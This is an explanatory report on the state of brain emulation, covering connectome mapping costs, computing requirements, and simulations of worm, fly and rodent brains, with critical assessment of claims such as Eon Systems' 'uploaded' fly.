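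Better software avoids that problem. Google's PATHFINDER, released in 2025, generates many ways of joining fragments into neurons, and a second model that uses wider context estimates which of the resulting shapes are plausible. PATHFINDER raised proofreading throughput 84-fold on high-quality electron microscope images, to 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. The tracing tool in *Probe-EM* (2026) cut manual proofreading time by 33.4 per cent.

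If PATHFINDER's rate is per hour of human work, a mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours, or about 3,700 person-years, which a large project could manage. A human brain would still take about 9 million person-years, so emulating one would require software that needs human help hundreds or thousands of times less often.

### The cost of a mouse connectome

In 2023, the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, estimated the cost of mapping a whole mouse brain with electron microscopes. Schons summarises its figures as $200–300 million for imaging, $7–21 billion for proofreading and up to 17 years of work. Payne's breakdown of the same estimate adds about $800 million for aligning the images and tracing the neurons by computer. Proofreading would make up roughly nine-tenths of the total. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* put the labour at about 100,000 person-years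 with the technology of the time.

The cost of proofreading depends on wages as well as software. Spending $7–21 billion on 100,000 person-years of work means paying $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year. Zanichelli and colleagues assume that a project could hire proofreaders for $10 an hour, or about $20,000 a year. At that wage, the same labour would cost $2 billion, which may be why their estimate for proofreading a mouse brain is much lower, at "upwards of $1 billion".

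Schons now thinks expansion microscopy, E11 Bio's barcodes and PATHFINDER make it possible to map the mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. In December 2024, Payne had predicted that the cost would fall a hundredfold within five years. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* rounds Wellcome's total to $10 billion, so a hundredfold fall would bring it to $100 million, the same as Schons's figure.

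The savings would have to come from every stage, because $100 million is less than Wellcome's estimate for imaging alone. Payne expects light microscopes to match the speed and resolution of electron microscopes at a tenth of the cost, and newer algorithms to make computer tracing 10 to 100 times cheaper. Barcodes would remove most of the proofreading. PATHFINDER could also do this, and its 7.4 million hours of proofreading would cost $74 million at $10 an hour.

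Each advance is real, but the $100 million figure is a forecast that depends on combining and scaling them. PATHFINDER's published speed is for electron microscope images, whereas barcodes need light microscopes, so a project could not simply multiply the two savings. E11 Bio planned to increase the volume it images tenfold every year. Five such increases from 0.01 mm³ would be enough for a mouse brain, but the later ones are much larger than anything the organisation has done. The New York Times (2025) reported in April that mapping a mouse brain would take "decades or centuries" with the methods then in use, and that scientists would need new techniques to finish in a decade.

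At the new price of $100 million for a mouse connectome, a human one would still cost about $120 billion if the cost rises in proportion to the number of neurons, or $240 billion if it rises with volume. Payne suggests that once the equipment exists, each further mouse brain might cost as little as $10 million, which would reduce the human figure to between $12 billion and $24 billion.

### Computing power at each level of detail

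The computing estimates vary far more than the scanning estimates, because nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom listed possible levels and estimated the speed required to run a human brain in real time at each:

| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Population model | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Spiking neural network | Spikes of individual neurons | 10¹⁸ |
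| Electrophysiology | Voltages and ion channels in many compartments of each cell | 10²² |
| Metabolome | Also the concentrations of small molecules | 10²⁵ |
| Proteome | Also the concentrations of proteins | 10²⁶ |
| States of protein complexes | Also the forms that groups of proteins take | 10²⁷ |
| Distribution of complexes | Also where in the cell they are | 10³⁰ |
| Single molecules | Random behaviour of each molecule | 10⁴³ |

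Even across the levels of detail that most of the 2007 workshop's participants favoured, from spiking networks to the metabolome, the estimated computing requirements vary by a factor of ten million. Existing machines such as El Capitan, a US supercomputer that runs at about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, can reach the lower end. The upper end would require millions of times that speed.

Zanichelli and colleagues narrowed the question by working out two reference cases. The simpler case treats each neuron as a single point and gives each synapse a fixed strength. In the more detailed case, each neuron has five compartments with their own ion channels, so it can represent some of the computing that dendrites do, and synapses briefly weaken or strengthen after use.

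Neither case is an upper limit, since a highly detailed neuron might need hundreds of compartments. Both leave out neuromodulators, glia and long-term plasticity, so even the detailed version would have fixed weights and be unable to form lasting memories. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate on their report's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, that a human emulation would need about 10 exaFLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory.

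### How many chips

The speed for the detailed case comes from multiplying the cost of each part by the number of parts. The model updates every neuron and synapse 10,000 times per simulated second. A neuron needs about 3.45 million operations a second and a synapse about 80,000:

86 billion neurons × 3.45 × 10⁶ ≈ 0.03 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

170 trillion synapses × 8 × 10⁴ ≈ 1.36 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

The total is 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, of which synapses account for 98 per cent. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, can perform about 67 × 10¹² ordinary 32-bit operations a second, so the model would need

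1.4 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 67 × 10¹² ≈ 209,000 chips

AI supercomputers would run a brain emulation more slowly than their peak speeds suggest. On paper, 100,000 H100s can exceed 100 exaFLOP/s, seven times the requirement, but they reach that speed with special circuits for multiplying dense grids of numbers at low precision. A brain's connections are sparse and irregular, so a simulation could make little use of those circuits.

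Arithmetic is also not the tightest limit. If each synapse takes 16 bytes to describe, 170 trillion of them take 2.7 petabytes, and the chips would have to read all of it 10,000 times a second. The chip counts for each requirement are very different:

| Requirement | Amount | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, updating everything at every step | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 209,000 |
| Reading the synapses at every step | 2.7 × 10¹⁹ bytes/s | 9 million |
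| Storing the synapses | 2.7 petabytes | 34,000 |
| Arithmetic, updating synapses only when spikes arrive | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 4,800 |

The last row shows the benefit of event-driven simulation. A typical neuron fires only about once a second, so nearly all of the 10,000 updates to its synapses are unnecessary. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating all the change since the previous spike at once. If that takes about 100 operations, the synapses need only 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in total. The neurons still need updating at every step, so the overall saving is about fortyfold. Higher firing rates would reduce the saving, as would sending spikes between thousands of chips.

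Event-driven simulation also removes most memory reads, which leaves storage as the main limit. Schons's estimate of 20,000 chips for a human brain made of the simplest neurons is consistent with this, since at 80 gigabytes each the chips would hold 1.6 petabytes.

A rough estimate from 2026, made with the help of an AI model, puts the requirement for the detailed case at 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, with long-term plasticity included. It also puts the memory needed for the synapses at 3 to 5 petabytes, and these figures don't match unless the model is compressed:

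3 × 10¹⁵ bytes ÷ 80 × 10⁹ bytes per chip = 37,500 chips

5 × 10¹⁵ bytes ÷ 80 × 10⁹ bytes per chip = 62,500 chips

The lower range depends on two kinds of compression. Storing most values as 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers would shrink the model from about 5 petabytes to 3.5, which needs about 44,000 chips. Deleting the weakest 50 to 90 percent of synapses might bring it down to 1 or 2 petabytes, or 12,500 to 25,000 chips. The estimate's range is rounded from these figures.

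The first step is fairly safe if sensitive calculations keep their full precision. The second is much riskier, because nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still behaves correctly after losing most of its synapses, and learning might later strengthen a synapse that is weak today. Without deletion, a more reasonable estimate for this level of detail is about 40,000 to 60,000 H100s, not counting memory for the neurons or the software.

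Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so 10,000 to 17,000 of them could store 3 to 5 petabytes with no deletion. El Capitan already has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory. In theory, it is also fast enough for the event-driven version, but not for one that updates every synapse at every step. If five compartments per neuron are enough, computing hardware is much closer to ready than scanning is. No existing computer comes close to meeting the needs of an emulation that has to track proteins.

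### Matching what the brain does

Other estimates of the brain's computing power are far lower. The best known is from Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software, and gave a less than 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed. About 15 H100s can supply 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, while the detailed reference case would need 209,000.

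Part of this 14,000-fold difference comes from how the operations are counted, and much of it disappears once a program stops updating idle synapses. One of Carlsmith's methods counts the spikes that arrive at synapses, about 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ a second across the brain, and allows 1 to 100 operations for each, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The event-driven model, which does not update idle synapses, needs 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for its synapses, which is within that range.

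The rest reflects a different goal. Carlsmith asked how much computing would match the brain's performance, by any method. A program could do that even if it replaced a whole brain region with a more efficient algorithm for the same job. An emulation has to reproduce the internal causes, so it must calculate the voltages in each compartment of each neuron even if a short formula would give the same behaviour.

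The futurist Ray Kurzweil had drawn the same distinction in 2005. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) recounts that he multiplied 10¹⁶ synaptic events a second by 1,000 calculations per event to estimate that emulating the brain would take 10¹⁹ calculations a second, but he thought 10¹⁶ would be enough to match the function of all its regions.

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) also uses 10¹⁶ FLOP/s as its central figure, within a published range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, but specifies that this is a unit of comparison, not a claim that this much computing would reproduce a human mind. Carlsmith's condition, "given the right software", is just as important, because an engineer must find out what a brain region computes before replacing it with an algorithm that needs less computing, whereas someone building an emulation hopes that copying the region will be enough.

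## Experiments on worm and fly brains

Biologists can already test that hope on two small animals, the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. Both have nearly complete wiring maps, and decades of experiments have shown what many of their neurons do. Modellers can therefore simulate the mapped neurons and compare the result with the living animal.

If the values missing from the wiring map come from separate measurements, or from one guess applied to every synapse, a model that behaves correctly is good evidence that the wiring accounts for much of the behaviour. The evidence is weaker if a program adjusts those values until the model behaves correctly, because very different networks can learn the same behaviour.

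### Simulating the worm

The 1986 map of the worm's nervous system covers 302 neurons and, according to Scientific American, about 5,000 synapses. Forty years later, nobody has used it to reproduce everything the worm does.

In 2004 the Virtual *C. elegans* project at Hiroshima University released a model of the worm's motor circuits that responded to a virtual poke on the head but did little else. The researchers knew the wiring but not the electrical properties of the neurons and their connections, so they used machine learning to find values that produced the right response. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* notes that several later projects had the same weakness.

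The best-known later project is OpenWorm, an international collaboration that shares all its software. In *OpenWorm*, Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014) described a simulation engine made of separate modules, so that a researcher can change one part of the simulated worm without rebuilding the rest. By the time of a second overview, also titled *OpenWorm*, the project had joined two main modules. Sibernetic simulates the body as it moves through a fluid or gel, and c302 builds networks of model neurons at whatever level of detail the user wants. A researcher could then delete a set of connections and see how the body's movement changed. OpenWorm is best understood as a set of tools for building and testing worm models, and it has not yet produced a complete worm.

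### How signals travel through a living worm

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, gave modellers the first direct measurement of what the worm's connections do. They used light both to activate and to record neurons in engineered worms. Every 30 seconds they stimulated a single neuron for up to half a second and recorded how the others responded. Across 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all the pairs in the head.

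Only 1,310 pairs, or 6 per cent, passed a strict statistical test for a reliable response. As expected from the wiring map, a neuron was more likely to respond if it had a direct synapse from the stimulated cell, and less likely the more steps lay between them. But many pairs with direct synapses showed no response.

Signals can also take indirect routes, so the researchers built a model to predict each pair's response from the whole map. They took the strength of each connection from the number of synapses and its sign (whether it excites or inhibits) from gene activity. Pairs that the model expected to respond strongly tended to respond more strongly. Across all pairs, however, the fit was so poor that R², the usual measure of agreement, was negative, meaning that guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. When they let a program choose the best strength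 and sign for every existing connection, the fit improved but remained poor.

Part of the explanation is that worm neurons also communicate without synapses. They release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that drift through the tissue and act on any cell with the right receptor. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment with mutant worms that cannot release these molecules normally. The mutants had fewer working connections, and their responses matched the wiring map somewhat better. In 53 pairs of neurons, the normal worms reliably showed a response and the mutants reliably showed none. Stimulating a neuron called RID, which has only a few weak synapses onto other cells, strongly activated three types of neuron that the model predicted would stay silent.

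The atlas was recorded from immobilised worms, whose added genes made them much less active than ordinary worms even when free to move. The model's assumptions about timing could also explain some of the mismatch. But the silent synapses and RID's effects were observed directly, without a model. The measured responses were also better than the wiring at predicting which neurons are active together without stimulation.

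The missing signals are a serious gap for emulation, but a better scan might fill it. Most of the 53 pairs had a matching peptide and receptor, so a map that recorded molecules as well as synapses might have revealed their links. Randi and colleagues suggest that fast peptide signals may suit the worm because it is small, and that the greater distances in a mammal's brain might make them slower or weaker.

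Modellers have since used the atlas to test their models. OpenWorm's *Master Reference List* includes it among the project's main validation data. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* compares it with an equivalent map, which the modellers made by stimulating a core set of simulated neurons one at a time.

### BAAIWorm

The most complete worm simulation so far is BAAIWorm, which Lei Ma's group at Peking University published in December 2024. The National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* describes a network of multi-compartment neurons connected by chemical synapses and gap junctions. The network drives 96 muscles in a soft body that moves through a simulated fluid. As the body moves, the food concentration around it changes, which alters the input to the sensory neurons.

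BAAIWorm reproduces the worm's style of movement in this setting. Because the brain and body are linked, its developers could also alter chosen connections and see how the movement changed. But they had to adjust the connection strengths and delays repeatedly until the neurons matched electrical recordings, so the movement doesn't test the wiring alone. The model's senses are also much simpler than a worm's.

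The National Biomedical Imaging Center says the model simulates all 302 of the worm's neurons, but other accounts give 136. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) classifies it as a model of one kind of behaviour, not a complete digital twin of the worm's nervous system. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, also judge that worm simulation has only begun to succeed, imperfectly and for a few behaviours.

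The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* describes a shortage of data as the obstacle to modeling the whole worm. Researchers have profiled gene activity in every cell of the worm and have stimulated and recorded neurons throughout its nervous system, but these datasets are still too small. Computing power is not the obstacle, since the worm has only 302 neurons.

### The fly's wiring and Shiu's model

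In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium, led from Princeton University, published the complete connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain. It contains 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Journalists sometimes give lower numbers because the best-known model of the fly brain uses an earlier version of the map. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) simulates the 127,400 neurons that proofreaders had finished by then, and rounds this to more than 125,000.

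Their model uses the simplest common kind of spiking neuron, a leaky point, and gives every cell the same electrical values. Two equations describe each one between spikes:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here *v* is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and *g* is the input it is receiving. The voltage adjusts over a time *T* of 20 milliseconds, and the input fades over a time *τ* of 5 milliseconds. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. After a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, the spike changes the input *g* of each neuron it connects to by

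w = number of synapses × (+1 or −1) × 0.275 millivolts

The number of synapses comes from the connectome. Shiu and colleagues determined the sign using software that predicts which neurotransmitter each synapse uses. If most of a neuron's synapses appeared to use GABA or glutamate, they treated the neuron as inhibitory. They treated all other neurons as excitatory, including those that release dopamine or serotonin, even though these chemicals often act as neuromodulators.

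The 0.275 millivolts is the only value they tuned. They chose it so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis (feeding tube), fires at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. The other electrical values came from earlier studies of flies. With these settings, one spike through one synapse raises the voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts, so about 160 excitatory synapses would have to act together to make a resting neuron fire.

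### How many predictions held

Shiu and colleagues compared 164 of the model's predictions with experiments on real flies, and 91 per cent were correct. They tested most of the predictions in a single screen, using light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and watching whether the proboscis moved. The model had predicted movement for 11 types, and 10 of them produced it. It had predicted no movement for the other 95, but 4 of those moved the proboscis too. The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent.

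That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most types do not move the proboscis. Predicting "no movement" every time would have been right for 92 of the 106, or 87 per cent. More informatively, the model identified 10 of the 14 types that do move it, with only one false positive. Excluding the screen, the model was right on 84 per cent of the remaining predictions.

Some of those predictions were surprising. Biologists had thought that the taste neurons called Ir94e made food more attractive, but the model indicated that they suppress feeding. When the researchers activated these neurons with light, the flies extended the proboscis less often to weak sugar but still did so for strong sugar, as predicted. In the circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of sensory neurons have similar numbers of synapses onto the same cell, 103 and 78. The model predicted that only the first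 group would activate it strongly, and recordings confirmed this. The difference seems to depend on inhibitory neurons elsewhere in the circuit, and counting direct synapses would not have revealed it.

The result depended on the exact wiring. The sugar neurons activated MN9 in every simulation with the real connection strengths, but in only 1 of 100 simulations after the researchers shuffled the strengths at random. The one tuned value mattered less. Raising or lowering it by 30 per cent, with some adjustment of the sensory input, reduced overall accuracy from 91 per cent to 88 and 85 per cent.

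Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a resting neuron has no effect. In a living fly, a neuron can cause movement by inhibiting another cell that was suppressing it, which may be why the model failed on a cell type called Phantom. It also failed on Usnea, which seems to work by releasing neuropeptides. The model leaves these out, along with gap junctions and internal states such as hunger, and Shiu and colleagues do not expect its exact firing rates to be right. The model is good at predicting which neurons matter for certain reflexes, but not the full activity of a fly's brain.

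### Fixing the wiring and training the rest

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, tried a different way of filling the gaps. They modelled the motion-detecting part of the fly's visual system, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They took the connections, and the number of synapses in each, from the connectome. They assumed that neurons of the same type shared their unknown properties, which left only 734 values to find.

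The researchers found the 734 values by training the network on a task. They gave it clips from an animated film and used standard deep learning methods to adjust the values until a small decoding network could compute from its activity how things in the picture were moving. The decoder received only one moment of activity at a time, so it could not detect motion by itself. Unlike digital twins of mouse cortex, the network was not trained on recordings of neurons.

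Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of their model and compared the predictions of the ten best with measurements from 26 earlier studies. The ten models' typical prediction was correct for all 32 cell types known to respond more strongly to either brightening or darkening. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells detect motion in particular directions.

When the researchers kept the real wiring but gave the 734 unknowns random values, the network still predicted most preferences for light or dark, but did badly on the direction of motion. Motion detection depends on comparing signals that arrive at different times, and a map of synapses does not show how quickly each cell responds. Training didn't help much when the network specified only which types of cell connect and lacked the detailed wiring.

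This is stronger evidence than most trained models provide, because the researchers tested the network on the activity of individual cell types, which they had not trained it to match. To train it, however, they had to know what the circuit was for. A century of research has made that clear for the fly's motion detectors, but nobody could specify an equally precise task for most of the human brain.

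### Eon's embodied fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that wants to emulate brains, released a video of a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean itself and then eating. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that the company had "uploaded a fruit fly". A few days later the company explained its methods in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Most of the parts already existed:

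| Part of the virtual fly | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Brain | Shiu's model, built from the connectome |
| Visual activity | Lappalainen's model; it had little effect on behaviour |
| Body | NeuroMechFly, a published physical model with 87 joints |
| Walking movements | NeuroMechFly's controllers, trained to imitate real flies |
| Links between brain and body | Settings that Eon's team chose by hand |
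| Nerve cord | Not included |

The program alternates between brain and body every 15 milliseconds. When the virtual fly touches sugar or collects virtual dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons. It then runs the brain model and reads a few of the neurons that carry commands to the body. One sets the walking speed, two steer, and others start grooming or feeding. The controllers turn each command into joint movements. The company compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine.

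In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, do what those controllers did. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* argues that leaving these neurons out makes the video almost useless as evidence for an upload. The controllers could already make the body walk and groom, so a few simple rules, such as "if there is dust, groom", could have replaced the connectome and produced a similar video.

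In *The digital sphinx*, a group led by Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, connected the fly body to a model of the worm's 302 neurons and trained an artificial neural network to translate between them. The fly walked even though worms have no legs, so walking doesn't show that a virtual animal has the right brain. The reviewers agreed with this warning but wanted stronger tests, such as replacing the worm's wiring with random connections. One suggested that the worm's network, which produces rhythmic movements of its own, might have helped the fly walk.

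How closely the experiment resembles Eon's fly is uncertain. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning, which trains a network by rewarding good results, to join the fly's parts together, whereas the company's own account describes hand-picked links and controllers trained by imitation. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus who helped make the visual model, said any random network attached in this way might produce a walking fly. Eon could have answered him by running its fly with shuffled wiring, but it had published neither a paper nor its code.

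Eon's engineers accept most of these limits. Philip Shiu, who built the brain model and now leads engineering at the company, told The Transmitter that the fly is not a full copy and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. The company also says in its account that the results do not prove that structure alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour. Futurism quotes co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross as calling the fly "a copy of a biological brain", which is hard to reconcile with these statements.

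The accuracy figures in press reports come from Shiu's original model, not the virtual fly. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* gives 95 per cent for the original model, which matches its 101 correct answers out of 106 in the proboscis screen. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) credits the virtual fly with 91 per cent, but this is the original model's score on all 164 predictions. Eon's account gives no accuracy figure for the virtual fly.

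### Adding the nerve cord

Biologists now have maps that include the nerve cord. According to Nexithon Technologies, a team from Google Research, the Janelia Research Campus and Cambridge published a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system in *Cell* in September 2026. The map contains 166,700 neurons and 124.2 million synaptic connections, and proofreading it took about 44 person-years. Only 40 per cent of the connections, or about 50 million, have proofread neurons at both ends. These details need some caution because Nexithon's article misattributes the 91 per cent figure.

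A second map, BANC, covers the brain and nerve cord of a female fly. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, used it to build a network of 172,433 neurons. They kept Shiu's equations and values, including the 0.275 millivolts, and did not train the network. They also ran the control that critics had wanted from Eon. It rewires the network so that each neuron has different partners but keeps the number and signs of its connections.

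The researchers first tested 15 pathways whose role biologists already knew, writing down the criteria for success before each test. Seven passed, four worked only with some addition or allowance, and four failed. In general, a group of neurons could drive its target if it supplied at least 2 per cent of the target's input.

One partial failure involved the fly's escape jump. When a fly sees something rushing towards it, a neuron called the giant fibre triggers the jump muscles. In the model, the giant fibre fired but the motor neuron for those muscles did not, because the two communicate mainly through gap junctions, which the map omits. The pathway worked once the researchers added a connection by hand to represent the gap junctions.

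The sugar pathway was among the seven successes, but it worked much less well than in Shiu's model, where driving the sugar neurons at 100 spikes a second activated MN9 every time. With the new map, that rate had no effect, and 200 spikes a second made MN9 fire only about twice a second. Water-sensing neurons, which activated MN9 in Shiu's model, had no effect on it in the new one. The discrepancy might come from differences between the two flies or in how the two teams traced their neurons. Either way, a value tuned on one connectome does not work equally well on another.

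The researchers then put the network in the NeuroMechFly body and released it in nine arenas that held 32 sources of odour behind walls. They repeated this with 20 simulated flies, each with different random input:

| Controller | Odour sources reached, of 32 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 30.25 | 95% |
| Rewired network | 5.80 | 18% |
| Measured wiring without the mushroom body | 3.45 | 11% |
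| Random walk at the fly's speed | 2.20 | 7% |

When the researchers replayed the recorded leg commands with the senses switched off, the fly reached only 2 per cent of the sources, so it was not succeeding by repeating a lucky route.

This is much better evidence than Eon's video that the wiring contributes to behaviour, but the connectome did not coordinate the joints. A fixed rule turned the activity of the leg motor neurons into steps. The rule also took the direction of turning partly from the mushroom body, a region that flies use to learn about smells, so it is unsurprising that the fly got lost without that region. In two of the seven successful pathways, activating neurons on one side made the correct legs more active but turned the virtual fly the wrong way.

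### Why most of these models cannot learn

Shiu's model and Eon's fly both have frozen weights, meaning their connection strengths never change, so neither can learn. Lappalainen's network changed during training, but this was a way to find unknown values, which were fixed before testing.

These models succeed because the tests do not require learning. Shiu and colleagues ran each simulation for one second, long enough for a taste signal to reach the motor neurons but too short for synapses to change much. Feeding and grooming are also largely innate in flies, so the wiring that develops as the fly grows contains most of what the model needs. The experiments are good evidence that wiring, excitatory or inhibitory signs, and one shared synaptic strength can explain much of such a reflex, but they provide little evidence about whether the same simplifications would work for behaviour that depends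 on experience.

Adding learning is difficult because a connectome is a snapshot of a dead brain. It shows how many synapses join two neurons but not how that number came about or what would change it. To work out the learning rule, researchers need to record the same neurons before and after learning, preferably in an animal whose wiring is also mapped. Zanichelli and colleagues found that datasets combining structure and activity from one individual are exceptionally rare. Many learning rules also depend on neuromodulators, which most models leave out.

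Minnick and colleagues added learning to one part of their virtual fly. Earlier experiments had shown that when a fly smells something while dopamine is present, the active synapses leading out of the mushroom body become weaker. After the researchers programmed this rule into the model, the virtual fly began to turn away from an odour it had approached before.

At first, the model's learning was not specific to the smell it was trained on. In a real fly, a smell activates 5 to 10 per cent of the Kenyon cells, the neurons that represent smells in the mushroom body. In the model, each of two test smells activated 68 per cent of them, and mostly the same cells, so training on one smell weakened the response to both equally. The researchers had to reduce the output of one class of neuron to 15 per cent of the value implied by the wiring. After that change, a smell activated a realistic share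 of Kenyon cells, and training on it had much less effect on the response to an unrelated smell.

They could make this correction because biologists had already measured how many Kenyon cells respond to a smell, and they could write the learning rule because biologists had studied the mushroom body for decades. To do the same for the rest of the fly's brain, researchers would need to know which synapses change, what triggers the change and how long it lasts. Images of dead tissue don't show any of these.

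## Recordings and simulations of mouse and human brains

Nobody can yet model a mammal's brain from its own wiring, as Shiu and colleagues did for the fly, because nobody has mapped a mammal's complete connectome. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, roughly 500 times as many as a fly, and the largest piece of mouse brain that anyone has densely mapped is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.2 per cent of the brain. Some researchers have therefore used statistical rules to fill in the missing wiring, either for a small piece of tissue in great detail or for a whole brain in much less detail. Others have recorded neurons' activity in a cubic millimetre of one mouse's cortex, mapped the wiring of the same tissue, and trained an artificial network to predict how its neurons respond.

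### The Blue Brain Project and the Human Brain Project

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss university EPFL, founded the Blue Brain Project in 2005. According to Vice's *Behold a virtual slice of rat brain*, the project aimed to build detailed simulations of a rat's brain and eventually a human's. In July 2009, Markram told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that it would be possible to build a human brain within ten years.

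Six years later, in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*, Markram, Muller and colleagues (2015) published a model of something much smaller, 0.29 mm³ of a young rat's somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. They called it a first draft. The model had about 31,000 neurons and 8 million connections. That is about 0.015 per cent of the roughly 200 million neurons in a rat's brain, and a human brain has nearly 3 million times as many neurons as the model.

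The neurons themselves were very detailed. The team sorted them into 55 types by shape and layer, and into 207 once they also took account of electrical behaviour. Their method, which the project kept for its later models, went roughly like this:

1. Place cell bodies in the volume at the densities that experimenters have measured for each type.
2. Give each cell the branching shape of a real neuron of its type, and divide it into compartments.
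3. Add ion channels, and adjust their numbers until the model cell fires as real ones do in a dish.
4. Form synapses wherever an axon passes close enough to a dendrite, then delete the surplus until the density of synapses is realistic.

The last step is the weakest, because two neurons whose branches touch do not always connect. Zanichelli and colleagues quote the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac, who objected that the method aims only for a brain "realistically connected in the statistical sense". There were few alternatives when the project began, because no one had yet mapped a large piece of mammalian cortex.

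Markram and colleagues reported that their simulations reproduced experiments on brain slices and living animals without tuning parameters. That is better evidence than a tuned model provides, but very different cells and synapses can still produce much the same overall activity, a problem modellers call degeneracy.

The project's most significant recent model, released in 2024, has 4.2 million neurons, about 2 per cent of a rat's total, and 14.2 billion synapses. The team reproduced several laboratory results with it, including the effect of switching off selected neurons with light. But they had to inject artificial noise to stand in for input from the rest of the brain, and they filled gaps in the data with measurements from mice, from rats of other ages and from neighbouring regions. Zanichelli and colleagues also point out that one of the model's main tests was a simulated touch to the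 whiskers, although the model represents a part of the cortex outside the whisker area.

The European Union launched the Human Brain Project in 2013, with roughly €1 billion to spend over a decade, and it took over some of Blue Brain's goals. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter to the European Commission criticising the project's narrow scope and the project's management. The project later changed its leadership and put more of its effort into shared data and software. It ended in 2023 without having simulated a human brain. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) says that Blue Brain produced useful tools and data, but that several of its original goals proved harder than expected.

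Markram's forecast was wrong by a wide margin. Seventeen years after the talk, nobody had built a human brain, and the project's own detailed models still covered only a small part of a rat's. Faster computers alone could not have made the forecast come true, because the team did not know which neurons connect to which.

### Simulations the size of a human brain

Simpler neurons make much larger models possible. In 2021 a group led by Tadashi Yamazaki in Japan described a simulation of the human cerebellum with 68 billion neurons, about four-fifths of the number in a whole human brain. The group modeled each neuron as a single point that leaks charge, and drew the connections from probability distributions based on anatomical studies. The model had only 5.4 trillion synapses, or about 80 per neuron. It ran on 82,944 nodes of the K supercomputer and took 578 seconds to simulate one second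 of activity.

The group tested the model on a reflex in which the eyes follow a moving scene. Its Purkinje cells, which carry the output of the cerebellar cortex, varied their firing between 50 and 80 spikes a second. Experimenters have measured rates from 20 to 100 in various animals, so the test was easy to pass.

Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, simulated all 86 billion neurons of a human brain on 14,012 graphics processing units (GPUs). They based the model on scans of one person, Jianfeng Feng, who led the work at Fudan University in Shanghai. They divided Feng's brain into about 24,000 blocks, each 3 mm wide, and gave each block neurons in proportion to its grey matter. They took the probability of a connection between any two blocks from diffusion MRI, which traces bundles of nerve fibres by how water moves along them. Within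 blocks, they connected neurons using general rules for the layers of the cortex, and at random outside the cortex.

The model therefore reflects Feng's own brain only at the scale of millimetres, and none of its individual connections come from Feng's brain. Diffusion MRI cannot show which direction a fibre carries signals. The average cortical block has about 830,000 neurons, and a block in the cerebellum has more than 40 million.

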